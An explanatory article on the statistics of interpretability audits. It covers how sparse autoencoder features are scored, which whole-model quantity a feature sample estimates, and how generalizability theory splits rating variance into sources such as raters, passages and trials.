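# Designing interpretability audits that estimate whole-model properties from feature samples

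## Features, circuits and how their interpretability is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by breaking it into components that a person can understand one at a time. An interpretability audit checks how far that attempt has succeeded for a particular model. The auditors pick some components, judge how well they can explain each one, and report a figure for the whole model, such as "70% of its features are interpretable." They usually judge a few dozen or a few hundred components out of thousands or millions, so the figure is an estimate. The size of its error depends largely on choices the auditors make before they start judging.

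### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is a neuron. Neurons are the obvious components to study, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons.

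A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activations x of one token and computes a much longer list of numbers, each of which is zero or positive:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from that list as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

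Training penalizes the reconstruction error and the total size of the f values. The second penalty pushes most f values to zero, so a few active entries have to account for each token. A feature is one entry i in the longer list, together with its direction d_i. The set of all features is a dictionary.

Dictionaries grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues worked mostly with 4,096 features from a toy model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on any one token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and feature ratings don't cover the rest.

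In the toy model, for example, the feature that Bricken and colleagues labelled A/1/3450 fires mainly on text in Arabic script. Its firing frequency is the share of all tokens on which its activation is above zero. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires. The Arabic share rises with activation, from a quarter of tokens where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5.

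Counting tokens therefore makes the feature look less specific than it is at high activations. Activation mass is the sum of a feature's activations over a corpus, so a token with activation 6 counts sixty times as much as a token with activation 0.1. Most of A/1/3450's activation mass comes from Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues focus on strong activations because these change the model's predictions most, which they can show fairly rigorously for a one-layer model but only argue heuristically for deeper ones.

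Activation mass can also be used to weight features against one another, and the weights differ widely. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) track how often each feature fires and note that those that fire very often tend to be less interpretable, so a few bad features can have a large share of the total weight. Dead features, at the other extreme, never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over 10 million tokens. By that definition, 2% of their smallest dictionary and 65% of their largest were dead, leaving roughly 12 million live features out of 34 million in the largest. The count depends on the text used. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B over 10 million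 tokens of web text, cut into short passages, and 15% of the features never fired. On a corpus closer to the training data, only 1% never fired.

Some researchers now doubt that interpreting a model requires an autoencoder. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offers the working hypothesis that most plain neurons are understandable, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an improved image model are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found neurons useful for detecting harmful text and for steering a model's behaviour. If they are right, auditors may end up rating neurons instead of features. The statistical problem would remain, because a claim about "most neurons" also describes a population too large to inspect by hand.

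### What the scores measure

An interpretability score measures how well a rater, who may be a person or a language model, can explain or predict a feature's behaviour. Several scoring methods exist, and they measure slightly different things.

The most direct way to score interpretability is to show a person a page of examples. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgment, and one of them scored features and neurons blind. The annotator saw text from a feature's whole activation range, divided into 11 intervals, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can seem to respond to only one if the annotator reads just its strongest examples. The rubric covered the annotator's confidence in an explanation, the explanation's specificity, and how consistently the examples and the feature's effect on the output fitted it. The median feature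 interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues put the threshold for "quite interpretable" at about 8, "very subjectively". The scores are one person's judgments, on a scale specific to this rubric.

Most automated methods use a written explanation of the feature. A language model reads passages on which the feature fires and writes a sentence about what they have in common. A rater, usually another language model, then uses that sentence to perform a task.

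In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, the rater sees the explanation and some new text and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 when they move together perfectly and 0 when the predictions are worthless. Bricken and colleagues used 60 snippets of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per feature. This takes a lot of computation, and Paulo and colleagues think much of it is wasted. A feature is off nearly all the time, so the main thing to predict is whether it fires, and an explanation should work as a classifier.

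"Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models" proposed detection and fuzzing as substitutes that take less compute. In detection, the rater reads the explanation and a set of whole passages, then says whether the feature fires anywhere in each passage. The score reflects how often the rater is right, so guessing gets about half if the feature fires in half of the passages. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the rater says whether the feature fires on those tokens. An explanation that names the right word but misses the context it has to occur in can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both. Both scores also depend on which passages are tested, because strong firings are easier to recognize than weak ones.

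Purity measures whether anything besides the explained concept activates the feature. In *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025), a language model rates whether natural passages express the concept not at all, partly or clearly. The method discards the "partly" cases and ranks the rest by the feature's activation, strongest first. Purity is the average precision of this ranking. For each passage that contains the concept, this means finding the share of passages up to and including that one that contain it, then averaging those shares. For example, if three of four passages contain the concept and the one that doesn't ranks third, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. If it ranks first, purity is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.64. *FADE* reports many cases in Llama 3.1 8B with a high simulation score and low purity, so the choice of scoring method can change how a feature is judged.

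With all four of these methods, a coherent feature can score low because its explanation is poor. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem with intruder detection, which uses no explanation. The rater sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature at a similar strength, and has to find the one that does not. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over levels of activation, and guessing gives 20%. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features and were right 65% of the time on average. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, its scores were mostly lower but ranked the features much as the human scores did (a rank correlation of 0.85).

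A figure of 65% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method that produced it. Even when the method is fixed, scores vary between raters, passages and repetitions.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Features say what a model represents at one place. A circuit is an account of how the model gets something done: a subgraph of its components or features, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a particular task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The usual test is to switch off everything outside the circuit, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see how much of the model's performance survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness:

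$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit alone} - \text{everything switched off}}{\text{full model} - \text{everything switched off}}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model on the test prompts. (Puri and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how far one can steer a model's output by changing a single feature.) Researchers apply the same kind of ratio to whole dictionaries. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their toy model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. This percentage measures the quality of the reconstruction and would be the same even if nobody could interpret any of the features.

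### Variance, standard error and confidence interval

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat interpretability findings as statistical estimates and quantify their uncertainty. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which standard analyses found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. They note that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

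The 65% of Paulo and Belrose is an estimate in this sense. It is an average over 56 features, and another 56 would have given a somewhat different average. Variance describes how much the individual scores differ: take each score's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the scores. The standard error describes how much the *average* would typically move if one repeated the whole exercise with new features. For n features drawn at random from a much larger dictionary, with standard deviation s, it is

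$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If many audits each computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

Suppose the 56 scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error would be 25/√56, or 3.3 points, and the interval would run from about 58% to 72%. Halving its width would take four times as many features.

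The score of any single feature is much less precise than that, because the human raters saw only 10 to 20 puzzles per feature. If a rater has a 65% chance of solving each puzzle for some feature, 15 puzzles give a score with a standard error of about 12 points. Some errors also do not shrink as n grows. If a rater is consistently too harsh, scoring more features does not remove the bias, and s/√n does not reflect it.

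### Why auditors sample

Careful human rating is slow. Bricken and colleagues called theirs labour-intensive and rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. At an assumed but plausible ten minutes per feature, one person would need more than 80 working years to rate a dictionary of one million features.

Language models are far faster than human raters. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing explanations for a million features costs $200, so an auditor could have a model rate every feature in a dictionary instead of a sample. But Paulo and Belrose regard human judgment as the gold standard, and model ratings as valid only insofar as they agree with it. Someone must therefore check that agreement on a sample of features that people have also rated. The passages are a sample in any case, since no rater reads every passage on which a feature fires.

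With a complete account of a model's mechanisms, nobody would need to estimate how much of the model is understandable, but such accounts have proved very difficult to get. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reports that researchers at the Alignment Research Center studied a set of tiny models, and that the largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 but failed. Full understanding was for years the main long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

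Auditors will therefore have to work with partial evidence and a limited number of judgments. They need to decide which features to rate, who should rate them, on which passages and how many times, and to work out how wrong the resulting figure may be.

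## Which property of the model the audit estimates

If 70% of an autoencoder's features are interpretable, those features could account for 50% of its activation, or for 90%. Auditors therefore need to choose their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate and the population it is defined over, before they rate any features. More ratings make an estimate more precise, but they can't correct for having estimated the wrong quantity.

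### Four estimands

Let $y_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ counts as interpretable and 0 if it does not. The definition has to include the cut-off. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) let raters answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", and any percentage computed from these answers depends on how the "maybe" answers are counted.

The *feature share* gives all $N$ live features the same weight:

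$$\theta_{\text{feature}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

The audit estimates the chance that a feature picked at random is interpretable. People would want to know this before browsing a dictionary or when comparing two ways of training autoencoders.

The *mass share* weights each feature by its activation mass $a_i$ over the tokens $x_t$ of a stated corpus:

$$\theta_{\text{mass}} = \frac{\sum_i a_i\, y_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad a_i = \sum_t f_i(x_t)$$

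This weighting suits someone who wants to explain what is active inside the model on ordinary text. The weights only make sense if all the directions $d_i$ have the same length. Otherwise, doubling a direction and halving its feature's activations would halve the feature's mass without changing the reconstruction.

A feature's share of activation can also be averaged in more than one way. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses mean dominance, which is the feature's share of the total activation on each token, averaged over tokens. Suppose the total activation is 100 on one token and 10 on another, and a feature contributes 10 to the first and 5 to the second. Its mean dominance is (10% + 50%)/2, or 30%, but its share of the mass is 15/110, or about 14%. The two differ because mean dominance counts every token equally, while mass gives more weight to tokens with higher total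 activation.

The *effect share* weights features by how much they change the model's output. To measure the effect of feature $i$, one sets its activation to zero, runs the rest of the model on the altered activations, and compares the next-token probabilities $p_{-i}$ with the original $p$:

$$\theta_{\text{effect}} = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, y_i}{\sum_i e_i}, \qquad e_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p(x_t),\, p_{-i}(x_t)\big)$$

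Here $D$ is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, such as the KL divergence. It is never negative, so helpful and harmful effects can't cancel. This estimand suits audits of the model's behaviour rather than its internal activity. It needs the most computation, since every feature requires its own runs of the model. The weights are also less reliable than they seem, because the later layers are nonlinear and the effects of removing features one at a time do not add up to the effect of removing them together.

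Finally, an auditor may want to know whether the dictionary contains *any* feature of a given kind, such as one that fires when the model is about to deceive a user. If $k_i$ is 1 for features of that kind and 0 for the rest, the estimand is

$$\theta_{\text{exist}} = \max_i k_i$$

One feature in 20,000 is enough to make this value 1. A high feature share is not evidence either way, and a random sample will usually miss a single feature, so this question needs separate methods.

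### An illustration with 20,000 features

Suppose an autoencoder has 20,000 live features, divided into dense features that fire on many tokens, medium features, and rare features. All the numbers are invented, and every feature within a group has the same mass.

| Group | Features | Share of mass | Interpretable | Mass of one feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 200 | 40% | 30% | 0.2% |
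| Medium | 3,800 | 45% | 70% | 0.012% |
| Rare | 16,000 | 15% | 80% | 0.0009% |

The number of interpretable features is 60 + 2,660 + 12,800 = 15,520, so the feature share is 15,520/20,000, or 77.6%. The mass share is

$$0.40 \times 0.30 + 0.45 \times 0.70 + 0.15 \times 0.80 = 0.555$$

or 55.5%. Both figures are correct. The gap of 22 points arises because one dense feature has as much mass as 213 rare ones and is much less likely to be interpretable. A simple random sample of 100 features would contain one dense feature on average, so 40% of the mass would hang on a single rating. (Sampling the groups separately avoids this.) The table does not determine the effect share. If effects are also equal within each group, it lies somewhere between 30% and 80%, depending on which group does most to the output.

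Feature weights are unequal in practice. In the dictionaries that Zhang and Wang tested, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on a token. The difference in interpretability is smaller. Zhang and Wang gave a language model each feature's explanation and had it rank three passages by activation. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. In about a third of the autoencoders, the dominant quarter scored at least as well as the rest.

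A small gap between quarters doesn't show that the feature share and the mass share are close, though, because quarters are a coarse division. In the illustration, the top quarter would hold 5,000 features, only 200 of them dense, and 70.4% of it would be interpretable, against 80% of the other quarters. Comparing only quarters would show a gap of about 10 points and miss a group in which 70% of the features are uninterpretable.

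### The list the features come from

A random sample supports conclusions about the list the auditors drew it from, called the sampling frame. Published studies use quite different frames, but readers who see only the headline percentages will not notice the difference.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raters judge 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. The features came from 30 autoencoders for Pythia and 24 for Gemma, at various layers and sites in the network, so raters saw five features per autoencoder for Pythia and eight for Gemma. The totals would be respectable samples from a single autoencoder, but if the true feature share of one autoencoder is 70%, five features estimate it with a standard error of 20 points.

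The study was designed to compare ordinary autoencoders with Gated ones, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. The wide spread was an advantage for this purpose. Each rater judged both types at the same layer and site, so differences between raters and layers cancelled out. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The data give a usable estimate of the difference between the methods, but not of the feature share of a particular dictionary.

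In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 12 attention layers of GPT-2 Small and inspected 30 random live features from each autoencoder. Between 60% and 97% of the sampled features in each layer were interpretable, and the average across layers was 80%. That average weights layers equally, so it estimates the interpretable share of all live features only if every layer has about the same number of them.

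Leaving out dead features is reasonable, but it changes the feature share. If half of a dictionary is dead and 80% of the live features are interpretable, 40% of the whole dictionary is interpretable. The mass share stays the same because dead features have no mass.

Filtering can go much further than that. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an autoencoder that picks, for each token, the layer that matters most for the model's prediction. Zeng and colleagues compared it with several others, including TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations per token, and RouteSAE, which learns which layer to use. All had 16,384 features. Before sampling, they kept only features that reached an activation above 15 and had at least four active contexts in 10 million tokens. This left 5,319 features for ScopeSAE, 2,916 for TopK and 2,784 for RouteSAE. GPT-4o then scored 100 random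 features from each pool on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.44, 4.15 and 4.25 respectively.

The filter removed mostly live features, since 97% of TopK's features and nearly all of ScopeSAE's were live. ScopeSAE's average of 4.44 therefore covers only a third of its dictionary, and TopK's 4.15 covers less than a fifth. If features that fire strongly are easier to interpret, the harsher selection raised TopK's average more, and ScopeSAE's real lead is larger. But the dictionaries' activations may also differ in scale, which would make a fixed threshold stricter for one than the other, so the direction of the bias is hard to determine. Sampling from all live features, or from the same fraction of each dictionary, would have avoided the problem.

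Few studies report more than one estimand. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report two in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small models to have a hidden quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and tested whether interpretability methods could reveal it. In the autoencoder test, they ranked 16,384 features by how much the training had raised their activation and kept the top 150. A language model then judged from each feature's label whether it was relevant to the quirk, and features without a label were excluded. For each prompt, they computed a feature fraction, which is the share of relevant features among those whose activation had risen, and a mass fraction, which is the share of the total rise that came from relevant features. They then averaged each fraction over prompts. The two fractions have the same form as the feature share and the mass share, but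 they cover only top-ranked features and measure relevance to a quirk rather than interpretability.

The two measures sometimes disagreed about whether a model exceeded the noise floor, a threshold based on scores for models with a different quirk. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, one of twelve models exceeded it on feature fraction (0.062 against 0.057) and none did on mass fraction. On prompts about food, one of the Italian-food models exceeded it on mass fraction only. Szablewski and colleagues fitted each threshold to just seven scores, so these disagreements may well be due to chance, but choosing one measure over the other would still have changed the number of successes.

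### From the autoencoder to the model

The feature share, the mass share and the effect share are all properties of an autoencoder on a corpus. They don't directly describe the model, because the autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of the activations and because the shares can depend on which autoencoder the researchers happened to train.

The exact version of the reconstruction formula has an error term:

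$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The error $\varepsilon(x)$ is not a feature and is not in any sampling frame. Rating every feature in the dictionary would tell auditors nothing about it, so they have to report its size separately. For Gemma-2B, Kissane and colleagues report side by side that 66% of the sampled features were interpretable and that the reconstruction recovered 75% of the loss. Loss recovered is the faithfulness ratio applied to the whole dictionary, with the activations set to zero as the baseline.

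Multiplying 66% by 75% does not show that half of the layer is understood, because one figure is a share of features and the other is a share of predictive performance. Loss recovered is also an unreliable measure of how much the dictionary covers. Zeng and colleagues report 103% for ScopeSAE, meaning that the model predicted text better from the reconstruction than from its own activations. Yet the squared reconstruction error was 24% of the squared size of the activations, compared with 13% for TopK, which recovered less than 100%. An auditor should report both the loss recovered and the size of the error.

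The missing part is probably less interpretable than the rest. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a remainder that it can't. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, with the number of active features per token held fixed, the remainder stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew. When they trained new autoencoders on each part, the features from the remainder were less interpretable. The remainder also raised the prediction loss in proportion to its size. A larger dictionary will shrink the error somewhat, but it probably won't remove the remainder.

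The choice of autoencoder is a problem even when reconstruction is good. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then matched the features of one autoencoder one to one with those of the other, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The autoencoders shared 42% of their features on the small model Pythia-160M, but only 30% on Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

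Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Features found in only one run tended to score lower on interpretability, but a good number had clear explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the feature it was paired with in the other run had almost nothing in common with it. This matters most for the existence question, because if a dictionary has no feature for deception, the model may still represent deception in a way that another training run would have found.

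The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with little data. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Automated interpretability scores showed no consistent trend, and autoencoders trained on less data often scored higher. Two dictionaries can therefore have similar average scores and almost no features in common, which is a bigger problem for an audit that needs a definitive list of features than for one that estimates an average.

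An auditor who wants a figure for a training method, rather than for one autoencoder, can sample training runs as well as features. The estimand is then the average feature share over all the autoencoders that the method could have produced. With $R$ runs and $n$ rated features from each, the standard error is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{feature}}^2}{R\,n}}$$

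where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the true feature share between runs and $\sigma_{\text{feature}}$ is that of $y_i$ within a run. Take the illustration again, where $\sigma_{\text{feature}}$ is about 42 points, and suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 3 points (also invented). Rating 400 features from one run gives a standard error of 3.7 points, although the usual formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ would give 2.1. Rating 100 features from each of four runs takes the same number of ratings and brings it down to 2.6. If training three more autoencoders is too expensive, the honest course is to name the autoencoder and limit the claim to it.

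### Does any average over features describe a model?

A sceptic could conclude that estimating whole-model properties from feature samples is misguided. If a dictionary is one of many ways to decompose the activations, then its features aren't parts of the model in the way that households are parts of a country, and an average over them describes only the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and reject the idea that they are a complete list of what the model uses.

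This objection is strong against the feature share. Suppose a new autoencoder for the illustration splits each of the 12,800 interpretable rare features into two equally interpretable halves and changes nothing else. Now 28,320 of 32,800 features are interpretable, so the feature share has risen from 77.6% to 86.3%, although nobody understands the model any better. Near-duplicates are also a problem in practice. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features with almost the same decoder direction, and in the median autoencoder the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many such partners as the average feature.

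The mass share is less vulnerable. In the example it stays at 55.5%, because each half gets half of the mass. Real retraining doesn't split features this cleanly, but there is some evidence that the features with the most weight also persist. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match for each feature. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or hardly ever, and the stable ones fired more than twice as often as the unstable ones.

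They then removed features in bulk, with four unstable ones for every stable one to make up for the difference in firing rates. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. If that pattern holds in larger models, the effect share should vary less between runs than the feature share does. Repeating an audit on a few seeds would test this inference.

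Gerasimov and colleagues also weaken the premise of the objection. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space. The autoencoders seem to have found the same structure and described it with different sets of directions, which would make the choice of directions partly arbitrary but not the structure itself.

A weighted average can describe something real if auditors name the autoencoder and the corpus and report the size of the reconstruction error. Another team could then check, and possibly disprove, a claim such as "On this corpus, interpretable features supply 55.5% of this dictionary's activation mass."

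A harder objection is that a feature's activity on web text may not reflect its relevance to the behavior being audited. Two models could both have an effect share of 90% on web text, while in one of them the other 10% includes everything that decides whether it will follow an instruction to delete files. Auditors who weight features by activity on web text can't distinguish the two models, however many features they rate. They would have to compute the weights on prompts where that decision comes up, which changes the estimand and possibly gives a very different number.

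## Splitting the variance of a score into its sources

Suppose a rater scores one feature at .8 and another at .5. The first feature may be easier to explain, but it may also have come with easier passages, and the same rater might have reversed the order on a second attempt. The standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$ does not separate these possibilities, because $s$ is the spread of the scores, whatever causes it. Auditors who want a smaller error need to know the causes. Testing each feature on more passages will help if most of the spread comes from the passages, but not if it comes from disagreement between raters.

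Generalizability theory splits the error in a score into parts with different sources and estimates the size of each part. Classical test theory had treated every score as a true score plus a single error. The psychologists Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963 for educational and psychological tests, and *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) set it out in full.

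### The vocabulary, from a writing test

Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains the method with an invented writing test in which examinees write essays on several prompts and raters score the essays. The examinees are the object of measurement, meaning that the investigator wants to know their scores. Prompts and raters are facets, which are sources of variation in the measuring procedure. The investigator would accept any suitable prompt and any qualified rater, so an examinee's ideal score, which Brennan calls the universe score, is the average over all of them. A real test uses only a few prompts and raters, and its error is the difference between the score it produces and the universe score.

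In a crossed design, every rater scores every examinee on every prompt. If each prompt has its own raters, the raters are nested in prompts. A crossed design takes more work but lets the investigator separate more sources of variance.

The analysis starts with a G-study (G for generalizability), a pilot that estimates variance components, which are the amounts each source contributes to the variance of a single score. In Brennan's example, that variance is .64. Real differences between examinees contribute .25, and differences in the difficulty of prompts contribute .06. The interaction between examinees and prompts contributes another .15, because different examinees do well on different prompts. A D-study (D for decision) then uses the components to predict the error of any design the investigator might choose. With three prompts and two raters, for instance, components that involve prompts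 but not raters are divided by three, those that involve raters but not prompts by two, and those that involve both by six.

The use of the scores determines which components count as error. An investigator who only wants to rank examinees can ignore the difficulty of the prompts, since a hard prompt lowers everyone's score. The remaining error, called relative error, consists of the interactions with examinees and has a variance of .09. If the scores are compared with a fixed pass mark, the difficulty of the prompts and the strictness of the raters also count as error. The total is called absolute error and has a variance of .12. Reliability is the share of the variance in the final scores that comes from real differences between examinees. It is .25/(.25 + .09), or .74, for ranking, and .25/(.25 + .12), or .68, for comparison with a pass mark.

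### A model for one interpretability rating

In an audit, the object of measurement could be a single feature. The facets are raters, stimuli and trials, where a stimulus is one set of test passages and a trial is one repetition of the same rating under identical conditions. Most scoring methods need passages on which the feature fires, so each feature has to have its own. Stimuli are therefore nested in features, written $s\!:\!f$. If every rater scores every feature on the same stimuli, a single score is

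$$X_{frst} = \mu + \nu_f + \nu_r + \nu_{fr} + \nu_{s:f} + \nu_{rs:f} + \nu_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all features, raters and stimuli, and each $\nu$ is a deviation from $\mu$ that averages zero. We assume that the deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of a single score. The table illustrates this with invented variance components for scores between 0 and 1.

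| Component | What differs | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\sigma^2_f$ | Features, in how explainable they are | .040 | 36% |
| $\sigma^2_r$ | Raters, in how strict they are | .002 | 2% |
| $\sigma^2_{fr}$ | Raters, in which features they find explainable | .010 | 9% |
| $\sigma^2_{s:f}$ | Passage sets for the same feature, in difficulty | .030 | 27% |
| $\sigma^2_{rs:f}$ | Raters, in which passage sets they find hard | .010 | 9% |
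| $\sigma^2_t$ | Repetitions of the same rating | .020 | 18% |

The total variance is .112. If each feature gets one rating, the reliability is .040/.110, or .36, for ranking features and .040/.112, which also rounds to .36, for judging a feature against a cut-off. Almost two thirds of the variance in scores comes from sources other than the features themselves, so ratings like these are too unreliable to pick out which features are interpretable.

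Auditors can add further facets, such as the language model that writes the explanations. A facet that is left out still affects the scores. If one model wrote all the explanations, a feature that this model happened to explain badly would look hard to explain in general, and the difference would count towards $\sigma^2_f$.

### Estimating the components

Suppose a pilot has 40 features, 3 raters, 5 stimuli per feature and 2 trials, which makes 1,200 ratings. The traditional way to estimate the components uses mean squares. For the raters, one averages each rater's 400 scores, sums the squared distances of the three averages from the overall average, divides by 2 (one less than the number of raters) and multiplies by 400. The rater averages differ partly because of strictness and partly because of everything else that varies, so the expected value of this mean square is a sum:

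$$E[MS(r)] = \sigma^2_t + n_t\sigma^2_{rs:f} + n_t n_s\sigma^2_{fr} + n_t n_s n_f\sigma^2_r$$

The expected mean squares for $r$ and for the interaction $fr$ share their first three terms. Subtracting the mean square for $fr$ from the one for $r$ and dividing by $n_t n_s n_f$ leaves an estimate of $\sigma^2_r$ alone. The other estimates come from similar subtractions. In the illustration, the expected mean squares are as follows.

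| Source | Expected mean square | Estimate of the component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $f$ | 1.520 | $[MS(f) - MS(fr) - MS(s\!:\!f) + MS(rs\!:\!f)]/(n_r n_s n_t)$ |
| $r$ | .940 | $[MS(r) - MS(fr)]/(n_f n_s n_t)$ |
| $fr$ | .140 | $[MS(fr) - MS(rs\!:\!f)]/(n_s n_t)$ |
| $s\!:\!f$ | .220 | $[MS(s\!:\!f) - MS(rs\!:\!f)]/(n_r n_t)$ |
| $rs\!:\!f$ | .040 | $[MS(rs\!:\!f) - MS(t)]/n_t$ |
| $t$ | .020 | $MS(t)$ |

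For raters this gives (.940 − .140)/400 = .002, as it should.

The estimate of $\sigma^2_r$ can be negative, even though a variance can't, because it is calculated from the difference between two mean squares. With only three raters, $MS(r)$ varies a lot from pilot to pilot. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, it will fall below $MS(fr)$ in about 14% of pilots like this one and make the estimate negative. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981), a review of work on the method from 1973 to 1980, attributes negative estimates to such sampling error or to a model that does not fit the data. The usual remedy is to replace the negative estimate with zero, which introduces some bias. Bayesian methods rule out negative values.

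Positive estimates may be just as imprecise, which is easier to overlook. In the illustration, the estimated $\sigma^2_r$ has a standard error of .0024, which is larger than the estimate itself. Shavelson and Webb describe simulations in which stable estimates for a facet required at least eight levels of it, such as eight raters or eight stimuli. Few audits will have that many raters. In Kishore's (2026) tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, which uses simulated data, three language models rate 120 short texts by English learners. The estimated variance in strictness between models is .077, with a 95% confidence interval from .020 to 4.136.

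Most analysts now use restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead of mean squares. It searches for the components that make the observed ratings most probable, after allowing for the fact that the overall mean is itself an estimate. With the R package lme4, the whole model fits into one formula:

```
score ~ 1 + (1|feature) + (1|rater) + (1|feature:rater)
          + (1|feature:stimulus) + (1|feature:stimulus:rater)
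```

The remainder is the trial component. In a balanced design, REML usually gives the same estimates as the mean squares, and in Kishore's data the two were identical to three decimals. REML's practical advantage is that it can handle missing ratings. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random to simulate unreadable answers from the models, no component changed by more than .001.

Neither method can separate two sources if the pilot never varied them separately. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of language models that score other models' answers, notes that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor." With one trial per rating, $\sigma^2_{rs:f}$ and $\sigma^2_t$ merge into a single residual of .030, so auditors can't tell whether repeating the ratings would help. If the whole .030 were noise between trials, averaging ten trials would cut it to .003, but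 with the illustration's components it would fall only to .012.

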